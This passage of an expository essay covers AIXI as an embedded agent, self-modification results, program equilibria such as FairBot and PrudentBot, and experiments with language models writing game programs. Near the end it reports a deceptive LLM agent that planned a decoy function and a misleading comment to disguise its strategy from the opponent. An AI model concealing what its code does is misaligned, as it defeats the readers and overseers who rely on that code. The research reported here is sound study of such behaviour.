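Another critic blamed AIXItl's failure on Rob's wiring. AIXItl outputs a string of bits, so a robot that runs it needs a component to turn the bits into commands. A bad component can make any program fail, for instance if it can't produce the command to move right. The critic considered Rob's wiring bad because it gives AIXItl no access to the other registers, and argued that an AIXItl with better wiring would still be AIXItl. The critic added that people would do no better in the game, since nobody can reprogram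 their own brain by force of will.

Soares replies that human limits are no reason to expect less of an ideal artificial agent. If a machine's output can overwrite its program, the machine is certain to be AIXItl only until the first rewrite. After that it runs whatever AIXItl wrote, and that program may not have a model of its environment. AIXItl's theorems assume a machine that keeps applying the same rule.

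As the critic says, AIXI's definition doesn't specify which parts of the world its outputs control. The outputs could control a robot's registers, as they do when AIXItl submits programs from outside. The difficulty arises only when those registers also hold the program that chooses the outputs.

### A virtual AIXItl with a backup

One proposal tries to get around this difficulty by letting AIXItl replace Rob's program temporarily. The machine would repeat the following steps:

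1. It gives its current state to a "virtual" AIXItl as a percept.
2. AIXItl outputs a new program for the robot.
3. The machine saves a backup of itself, for example in a register that isn't running.
4. It runs the new program to the end.
5. It reloads the backup.

AIXItl writes its programs in a language in which every program eventually stops and none can directly access the backup. The machine adds to each program the instruction to reload the backup. AIXItl thus remains a Cartesian agent that receives one robot configuration and outputs another. It doesn't detect that it exists only as a backup while its programs run.

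This arrangement could satisfy Omega. The check covers only the first eight registers, and the last waiting loop may start any other register, so the backup could sit in register 8 or later and take over after the trade. However, Omega's pattern contains loops that run until the outside world advances. A language that guarantees that programs stop would normally forbid such loops, so it would need a special instruction to produce them.

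The proposal therefore refutes the claim that a machine running AIXItl can't rewrite its code. Soares says elsewhere in the discussion that one could probably make a useful variant of AIXItl with access to its program registers. But he considers this a backwards way to study self-modification, compared with using a model designed for the purpose.

But the backup is now a part of the machine that AIXItl doesn't control. The proposal's author acknowledges this and adds that an Omega could restrict the backup. AIXItl's programs could then handle the backup themselves, for instance by moving it to a separate disk when a register has to be empty.

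Soares had earlier described a game that is harder to win this way, in which the other robot brings over a valuable item only if Rob's code is exactly the smallest program that never does anything. Rob has to move next to the other robot and then erase itself permanently, because a program that reloads a backup is not the smallest program that does nothing. An AIXItl outside the game could arrange this and collect the reward. A virtual AIXItl on Rob's machine would have to erase itself with no way to restore itself, so it could return only if another machine restored it later.

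### A winner that knew the rules

The small program that beats AIXItl doesn't learn anything. Soares calls it a hard-coded strategy and hardly a rational agent. One critic says it succeeds because its author knew how Botworld and Omega work. By this account, any agent that could overwrite its own registers but didn't know the rules, whether or not it resembled AIXItl, would very probably replace itself with something useless before it learned them.

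The small program's advantage is also limited to one pattern. Suppose there are $n$ equally likely versions of Omega, each looking for a different pattern. The program has the right pattern for one of them, where it earns 99 dollars more than AIXItl. With the others it can earn at most 1 dollar, which AIXItl can earn by staying at home. On average, the program earns at most $99/n$ dollars more than a trained AIXItl, or about 10 cents if there are 1,000 versions. An agent that read Omega's code and wrote whatever pattern it found there would earn 99 dollars more than AIXItl with every version.

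Soares expects an ideal self-modifying agent to work out what Omega requires after enough games, especially as Rob can read Omega's code. The game offers a reward that AIXItl can't reach from inside Rob's machine, but Soares doesn't present a general agent that reaches it.

A programmer could combine the two programs by running AIXItl with a built-in routine that writes the pattern whenever Rob stands in front of Omega, then returns control to AIXItl. This hybrid would do better than plain AIXItl in the game and act the same elsewhere. It supports Soares's literal claim about programs inside the world, although the programmer would have solved the problem for the agent.

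### AIXI as an inhabitant and as a yardstick

When AIXI loses because it neglects one of its effects on the world, redrawing the boundary between agent and environment may turn that effect into an action. In the Precommitment game, AIXI neglects the fact that Omega reads its program. If AIXI instead submits a program from outside the game, it controls what Omega reads. The game therefore counts against AIXI as an agent inside the world, but not as an external standard for measuring the programs that run there.

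This yardstick has a simple formula. Let $R_\mu(p)$ be the expected reward when a robot in world $\mu$ runs program $p$, and let $w_\mu$ be the weight of that world. The best program to install is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \sum_\mu w_\mu\, R_\mu(p),$$

where $p$ ranges over all programs that fit on the robot's machine. There are finitely many of these, so a best one exists, and by definition none of the others has a higher average. An outside AIXI whose only action is to choose $p$, and which uses the same weights, would choose $p^*$. The worlds in the sum can include Omega or anything else that reads code.

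The program $p^*$ need not resemble AIXI. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) contrasts Legg's measure, which ranks AIXI first, with Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which covers only the policies that a given machine can carry out within its limits. An agent in Botworld is restricted to such policies too.

Soares considers the defence that AIXI is only a standard of comparison, and answers that Legg and Hutter's measure assumes the agent is separate from its environment, so it doesn't directly apply to embodied agents, and that it is unclear how to adapt it in general. The formula above adapts it for one case, in which somebody outside the world installs a program once and nothing in the world reacts to how they chose it. Unlike universal intelligence, which ranks policies, the resulting new scale ranks programs.

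An AIXItl inside the world can't always move the boundary between agent and environment far enough, because whatever makes its choices is a physical object that has effects besides the actions it chooses. In Soares's HeatingUp game, for example, Omega reacts to its waste heat.

### What moving the boundary costs

When an agent inside the world can choose its own code, it also chooses its successor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this with actions that consist of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. Whether the agent chooses a good successor depends on how it predicts the future.

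Everitt and colleagues call an agent ignorant if it predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whichever successor it names. Such an agent rates all successors as equally good, so it may install one that ruins it. They remark that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI's formula contains the same assumption, because it maximizes over every later action as if AIXI would still be there to choose it.

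AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that at some point stop responding to its outputs and follow another program instead. Some participants in the discussion of Soares's game argued that AIXI could use such hypotheses to reason about successors. But AIXI would need to give the right hypotheses enough weight before its first rewrite, when it has not yet observed what any rewrite does, and it can't learn from that rewrite if the rewrite destroys it.

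A "realistic" agent predicts that its successor will choose the later actions, and judges the results by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every successor it installs will make choices as good as the original's would have been, judged by the original's goals. The guarantee covers only situations that arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had similarly concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its own goals. The paper cites the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. To win the Precommitment game, a Gödel machine would have to prove something about Omega, so it would need premises that describe Botworld.

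The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that percepts don't depend on the agent's modifications. Omega violates this assumption, and the conclusion can then fail. Once Omega has approved Rob's registers, it drops its cargo in step 3 whatever Rob does. An agent that could still choose freely, and could carry both cargoes, would keep its own dollar and end up with 101 dollars. The program that Omega demands gives the dollar away and ends up with 100. Installing that program is the right decision in step 2, when the alternative is to earn 1 dollar, but in step 3 the successor makes a worse choice than the original agent would have.

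Even without an Omega, the guarantee requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the assumption that the environment doesn't react to modifications, but let the agent choose actions whose value is up to $\varepsilon$ below the best. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and each step of delay multiplies their value by $\gamma$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the loss in future value can be as large as

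$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, future rewards are worth at most 10 in total, and after 67 steps the agent may have lost all of that value. An agent that tolerates small losses may install a successor that will cause a distant disaster, because discounting makes the disaster count for little. Tětek and colleagues find no such growth in losses if the agent optimises perfectly but its beliefs, goals or discount rate are slightly wrong. Their formula describes the worst case, and many imperfect agents would do better.

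As long as the compulsory backup in the virtual AIXItl stays intact, it prevents this kind of decay by always restoring the same program. It also prevents AIXItl from making a permanent change to itself, even when the environment rewards such a change.

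## Games between programs that read each other's code

In the Precommitment game, Omega read Rob's registers, and Rob lost the trade unless his program fit the pattern. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's action. Two programs can cooperate in this setting where two players who can't read each other's code would not. An agent built like AIXI often fails to get this benefit if it is one of the programs.

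### A dilemma for programs

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two programmers whose programs run on the same computer. Each program decides whether to open its programmer's disk space for public use. Both programmers are better off if both disks are open than if neither is, but each does best when only the other's disk is open. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual payoffs, a player earns the following:

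| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who choose their actions separately therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Choosing a program differs from choosing an action because the other program can react to the choice. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could earn more by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, just as mutual defection is an equilibrium of the original game, but there are other program equilibria too.

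### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other program's. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

The same device supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by acting independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others can hold that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this amount is 1. Suppose the first player's program cooperates half the time and the second player's always cooperates, but each defects if the other's text differs from the agreed one. The first player earns 4 on average and the second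 earns 1.5. The second player can't gain by switching programs, because they would then earn at most 1.

Cooperation based on matching text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program defects against a copy of itself if a single comment differs. Changing a comment could save an agent from an environment that punishes one exact text, but here it lowers both players' scores by 2 points. If there were many such programs, they would cooperate only within groups that shared identical code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a war between incompatible cliques.

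### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues looked for programs that could recognise a cooperative partner with different code. Their program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects if there isn't. Peano arithmetic is a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, and about programs when they are encoded as numbers. As long as it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

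When FairBot plays another FairBot, each cooperates if it can prove that the other does. The outcome is less obvious here, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with that rule. One might expect each proof search to become circular and fail, so that both defect.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. Let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it can prove $\varphi$. The premise means that if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true. We assume this whenever we trust a proof, but the system can prove it only for statements that it can also prove outright.

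Let $A$ be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The code of the two programs gives us

$$\Box B \to A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box A \to B .$$

A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each part. Each program would then have the proof it needs, and both would cooperate. So the system can prove

$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B),$$

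and by Löb's theorem it can also prove $A \wedge B$. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains the key step informally: if we assume that a proof of cooperation exists, the program's condition is met, so it cooperates.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the proof of Löb's theorem for this case. The proof uses a self-referential sentence $\Psi$: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate."

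1. Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Then one can also prove that it has a proof. Together with $\Psi$ itself, this yields a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. The programs cooperate whenever such a proof exists. So if $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate.
3. This is exactly what $\Psi$ says, so we have just proved $\Psi$.
4. Since $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

The two FairBots don't need to share any text. They can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues also prove that FairBot treats two programs alike if they provably act alike against every opponent. So FairBot is a policy-dependent environment for the other player, while the copy-matching program is an implementation-dependent one.

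FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and illustrate it with a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it "cooperates" by not doing so, and nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

Their PrudentBot corrects the fault with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against a program that always defects. The second proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption because FairBot defects when its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic alone can't prove that a search of its own proofs will fail. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional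 cooperators.

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program somebody can write an opponent that defects only against it.

### Searches with a limit

FairBot as described can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch and colleagues study versions that give up after checking every string of up to $k$ characters. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with such a limit. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default.

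The limit on proof length matters even against an opponent as simple as a program that always defects. With $k = 10$, CUPOD cooperates, because no proof that the opponent defects fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that two copies of DUPOC cooperate if $k$ is large enough. It also shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because in their case a proof of defection is self-fulfilling. Two DUPOCs therefore earn 3 each and two CUPODs earn 1 each, even though CUPOD seems the more cooperative program. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95 percent guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

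DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too complex to analyse within the limit. The search also takes a huge amount of computation, because an alphabet of 100 characters gives $10^{2000}$ strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that a programmer can choose the search order and put the proof of mutual cooperation first, so that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second. This helps with opponents the programmer has foreseen. Critch and colleagues expect that smarter search methods could make DUPOC run on an ordinary computer, and leave open how much two versions could differ and still cooperate.

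Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The formalization settles what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit, a question Critch and colleagues had left open.

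The two programs are mirror images, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in one gives the other. Critch and colleagues had suspected that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but noted that a proof system might not treat the two words symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues built a symmetric proof system, in which exchanging the words turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. One program's search therefore succeeds exactly when its mirror image's does, so mirror images always take opposite actions against each other. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must be the defector. With our payoffs, it earns 5 and CUPOD earns 0.

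The formalisation also corrects an error about a program, defined by Critch and colleagues, that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". This program defects against everyone once its proof-search limit is large enough, whereas Critch and colleagues had said that it cooperates with unconditional cooperators. If the program defects, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole sentence true. A proof of the sentence would make the program defect and so make the sentence true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

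Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine remain unknown because they depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search of limited length fails, which is an open problem in logic. PrudentBot's second test often requires this kind of proof too. Two copies of a PrudentBot with limited search earn 3 each if the proofs they need fit within the search limit, but otherwise they defect and earn 1 each.

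### Simulating the other program

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

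When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At each level there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that the chain stops, so it ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or 19 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies the move it simulated, so they all cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

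Suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with probability $q$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)q$, and with our payoffs the other player earns

$$1 + 4\varepsilon + (3-5\varepsilon)\,q - (1-\varepsilon)\,q^2 .$$

Full cooperation yields 3, while always defecting yields $1+4\varepsilon$, which is 1.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The expression is highest at $q=1$ if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3, so two of these programs form an equilibrium for any such $\varepsilon$.

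Simulation needs no proofs, so it can be used on code that is hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example, since it may be impossible to prove anything useful about their outputs. Simulation is also unaffected by comments and other differences in code that don't change behaviour. However, like FairBot, the simulating program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, a problem that Oesterheld discusses in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

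With three players, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this is more than 1 and the tree may grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program looks for the first number below $\varepsilon$, and the position of that number sets how many levels of simulation it may use. It passes on the list with some of the first numbers removed, so the simulated programs have fewer levels left and the process stops. Programs based on simulation can reach essentially all of Tennenholtz's equilibria with a shared list, but Cooper and colleagues prove that they can't reach them all without one.

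Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asks whether programs that simulate their opponents would cooperate with programs that look for proofs. In the simplest case, Löb's theorem again suggests that they would. Suppose FairBot looks for a proof that the simulating program is certain to cooperate. If there is a proof, FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program copies it and so is certain to cooperate. This argument shows that the statement is true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it has one.

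### AIXI as the submitted program

Now let one of the two programs be a Cartesian maximiser such as AIXItl. It receives the other program's code as a percept and chooses the action with the higher expected reward. Let $c$ be the probability it gives to the other program cooperating. If it treats this probability as independent of its own action, cooperating is worth $3c$ and defecting is worth

$$5c + (1-c) = 1 + 4c .$$

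Defecting scores $1+c$ more than cooperating, whatever $c$ is, so the maximiser defects. FairBot then finds no proof that the maximiser cooperates, so it defects too. The maximiser gets 1, while another FairBot in its place would have got 3.

The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, as Barasz and colleagues remark, with the other program as the predictor. AIXI may also believe that the other program's action will match its own. Let $w$ be the weight on hypotheses that say so. On those hypotheses, cooperating is better by 2, and on the rest it is worse by $1+c$. The maximiser cooperates if

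$$2w > (1-w)(1+c) .$$

If it otherwise expects defection, $c$ is 0 and $w$ has to exceed one third.

But the maximiser's cooperation isn't enough, because FairBot must also prove that the maximiser will cooperate. AIXI has no program for FairBot to prove anything about. AIXItl has one, but it takes an astronomical number of steps to choose an action. A proof that followed the calculation would be at least that long, and there may be no shorter one. If FairBot's limited search fails, it defects, and a maximiser that cooperates anyway gets 0. Over repeated games, AIXItl would correctly learn that it does better by defecting against this opponent, and it would keep getting 1 per game.

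Simulation could change this result if the game repeats and the other player submits Oesterheld's program on a computer fast enough to run AIXItl. If the simulated AIXItl starts from the same history as the real one, both choose the same action, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields $1+4\varepsilon$. AIXItl can therefore learn to cooperate, much as AIXI can learn to one-box in repeated plays of Newcomb's problem, and it loses little reward in such a game because of its Cartesian design.

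AIXItl's loss to FairBot therefore has two possible causes. In a single game, AIXItl may defect because it compares actions while holding the other program fixed. In repeated games, it loses mainly because nobody can verify what it will do, a problem shared by any program with unreadable code. As in the Precommitment game, neither loss contradicts AIXI's bound.

### Choosing which program to submit

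A maximiser could instead stand outside the game and choose the program that plays for it. The program text is then its action, as it was when AIXItl submitted Rob's program from outside Botworld, and the other program's response is an ordinary consequence of that action. The table shows what different programs earn against four opponents if proof searches have no limit. The last row shows what an outside maximiser earns once it has learned which opponent it faces.

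| Submitted program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against the copy-matcher | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy-matcher | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximiser that defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best program for each opponent | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

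When the maximiser is itself the submitted program, it does exactly as well as a program that always defects. But if it instead chooses which program to submit, it can earn the most that each opponent allows by submitting a copy-matcher against a copy-matcher and PrudentBot against FairBot.

If the maximiser has to choose before it knows the opponent, it picks the program with the best average. When all four opponents are equally likely, PrudentBot and the copy-matcher both average 2.5, and no single program can do better. Only the exact text of the copy-matcher scores 3 against a copy-matcher, and that text scores 1 against FairBot. The program that always defects averages 2.

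The outside position helps less when the other player is also choosing a program. Each player's best choice then depends on the other's, and Tennenholtz's theorem allows many equilibria. In one, both players earn 3; in another, both earn 1; and in a third, one player earns 4 and the other 1.5. A maximiser that expects the other player to submit an unconditional defector has no reason to submit anything else, and if both players expect this, both expectations are correct. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining, but don't solve them.

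Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria a population of eight programs would reach. The programs included DUPOC, CUPOD and the two unconditional ones, and the payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and $-1$ instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The programs always cooperate in one group of equilibria, always defect in a second, and cooperate 11 times out of 18 in the only remaining equilibrium, which is symmetric. DUPOC is the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

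The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. This shows that mutual defection is not inevitable, though the result depends on which programs are available at the start. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation.

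### How much a program has to reveal

All these results assume that programs can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. The belief can range from identifying the opponent exactly to containing no information about it.

Cooperation provably requires some information about the other program's behaviour. A player has undetectable deviations if they could replace any program they submit with one that takes whatever action they choose and that the opponent can't distinguish from the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which nobody mixes between programs have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

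In this game, both players defect in equilibrium if even one of them has such deviations. That player defects because they can switch to a defecting program without changing the opponent's response. The opponent won't cooperate with a defector, because always defecting guarantees them at least 1. AIXItl is close to this position when it faces a program that can't work out its actions, since that program can't tell a version of AIXItl that cooperates from one that doesn't.

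For intermediate cases, the researchers ran simulations with the same eight programs. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removes. Each program has a level of caution, $\alpha$. It cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least $\alpha$ to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

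Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, there is a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. With a caution of 0.5, the transparency threshold is 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code similarity. With a caution of 1, programs cooperate only under full transparency.

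Below the threshold, populations nearly always end in defection, though in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling. These figures assume that proofs of failed searches are too long to find. If they are short enough to find, programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. The exact numbers are also specific to these eight programs, though the theorem about undetectable deviations holds for any set of programs.

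### Language models as players

Until recently, people wrote the programs in these games by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models could read and write such programs. The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public code library. Given a strategy's code, the model had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The correct answers came from running each strategy.

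They used three versions of the code to check that the models weren't simply recognising well-known names. The first was the original, in the second they removed the comments and renamed the strategies, and in the third they scrambled nearly all names. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
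| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were following the logic of the code. They did worse on the 85 strategies that involve chance. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger at coding. The test is easier than what FairBot does, since it has only two possible answers and the opponent never reacts.

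For the writing test, agents based on the model Kimi K2 played each other with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds. An agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, while others were told to do so cooperatively, or to mislead the opponent where it helped. Each pairing played ten times. A second version of the experiment used the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour.

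Agents of all three kinds generally earned most when their opponent was cooperative. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate how populations of the three kinds would evolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over.

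The programs read each other's code less than the theory might suggest. They did so most in the first stage, then relied more on the record of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which don't need access to code. They could do this because each program played ten rounds against the same opponent. The single-round game that Tennenholtz and the others study has no earlier moves to rely on.

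In a separate experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar ones. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves over ten games of 20 rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The two copies had not agreed on a text, so their programs avoid the fragility of cooperating only with exact copies. However, the same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, which made them likely to be similar.

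Readable code can also mislead. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. The agent intended to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule, and to add a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule. The finished program had neither the decoy nor the comment, but it kept bland function names and reused the opponent's code to look familiar.

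A reader who relies on names and comments could miss what such a program does, but names and comments don't affect what FairBot can prove. FairBot does depend on receiving the code that will actually run, and Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their setup.

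## Environments that charge for computation

AIXItl did badly against FairBot because its calculations are too long for another program to check. Their length did not lower its reward in any other way. On a physical computer, however, calculations use time, memory and electricity, and an environment can lower the agent's reward for using them. Another agent may also notice the calculations and react to them.

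### Why universal intelligence treats thinking as free

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their measure. *Universal Intelligence* discusses several definitions that include it, such as Ray Kurzweil's, in which intelligence is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter consider such additions "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits on computation are unavoidable, they apply to every real agent anyway, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate quantity and call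 improving it a key goal of AI research.

Their measure does reward agents that learn from little data. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter uses RSA, a common method of encryption, to explain the difference between needing little data and needing little computation. Anyone who can split a certain large number into its two prime factors can read an encrypted message. A very short program can find the factors by trying every possibility, so AIXI has little to learn before it can decrypt messages. That program would take far too long on a real computer, but this doesn't affect AIXI's score.

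In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) regard it as a serious limitation that universal intelligence ignores how much computation an agent needs. Two agents that act identically in theory get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice.

### A price per step

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts $c$ for each step of computation, and three programs attempt it. A simple rule takes 10 steps and is right 60 percent of the time. A moderate search takes 1,000 steps and is right 90 percent of the time. An exhaustive search takes a million steps and is always right. A program that is right with probability $q$ and takes $t$ steps scores $q - ct$ on average.

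| Price per step | Simple rule | Moderate search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | −0.10 | −999 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −99.1 | −99,999 |

The exhaustive search is best if the charge for computation is below about one ten-millionth. The moderate search is best from there up to about 0.0003, and the simple rule is best from there up to 0.06. Above 0.06, it is best not to attempt the task.

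The environment is implementation-dependent because the fee depends on how a program finds its answers, not only on what they are. A program that looked up the exhaustive search's answers in a stored table might need only 20 steps for each one. It would have the same policy as the search, but its fee would be 50,000 times smaller.

If the environment charges any positive amount per step of computation, AIXI has no finite score. No program computes AIXI's actions, so its calculation would never finish and the charge would grow without limit. If the environment caps the charge, AIXI gets the lowest score that the cap allows. If an oracle supplied AIXI's action in a single step, the charge would be only $c$, but this amounts to deciding to charge AIXI almost nothing for its thinking.

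AIXItl does have a running time. It takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle, or about $10^{33}$ with $l = 100$ and $t = 1{,}000$. Even at the lowest positive price in the table, the charge is about $10^{25}$ per cycle, for a task with a reward of at most 1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl also has to check every proof up to some length $l_P$, which by Hutter's calculation takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps. With $l_P = 1{,}000$ bits, that is about $10^{307}$ steps.

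Increasing $l$ and $t$ makes this worse, because each extra bit of program length doubles the fee. We could instead reduce $l$ and $t$ to lower the fee. With a fee of one millionth per step and $t = 1{,}000$, the total per cycle stays below 1 only if $l$ is at most 9 bits, ignoring constant factors and the preparation. There are only 512 programs of that length, and they are too short to do much.

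If an environment only deducts reward for computation, AIXI's score without deductions is still an upper bound for every program. A program's average score after deductions is no higher than its score before them, which is no higher than AIXI's score before them. If the deductions also apply to AIXI, it falls below this bound, and even a simple rule outscores it.

### When another player notices the heat

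In Soares's HeatingUp game, computation produces heat that another player can detect, but the game doesn't penalize computation directly. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and working out how to exploit it takes a lot of computation. Omega can cooperate or defect. The table shows Rob's payoff first and Omega's second.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
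| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

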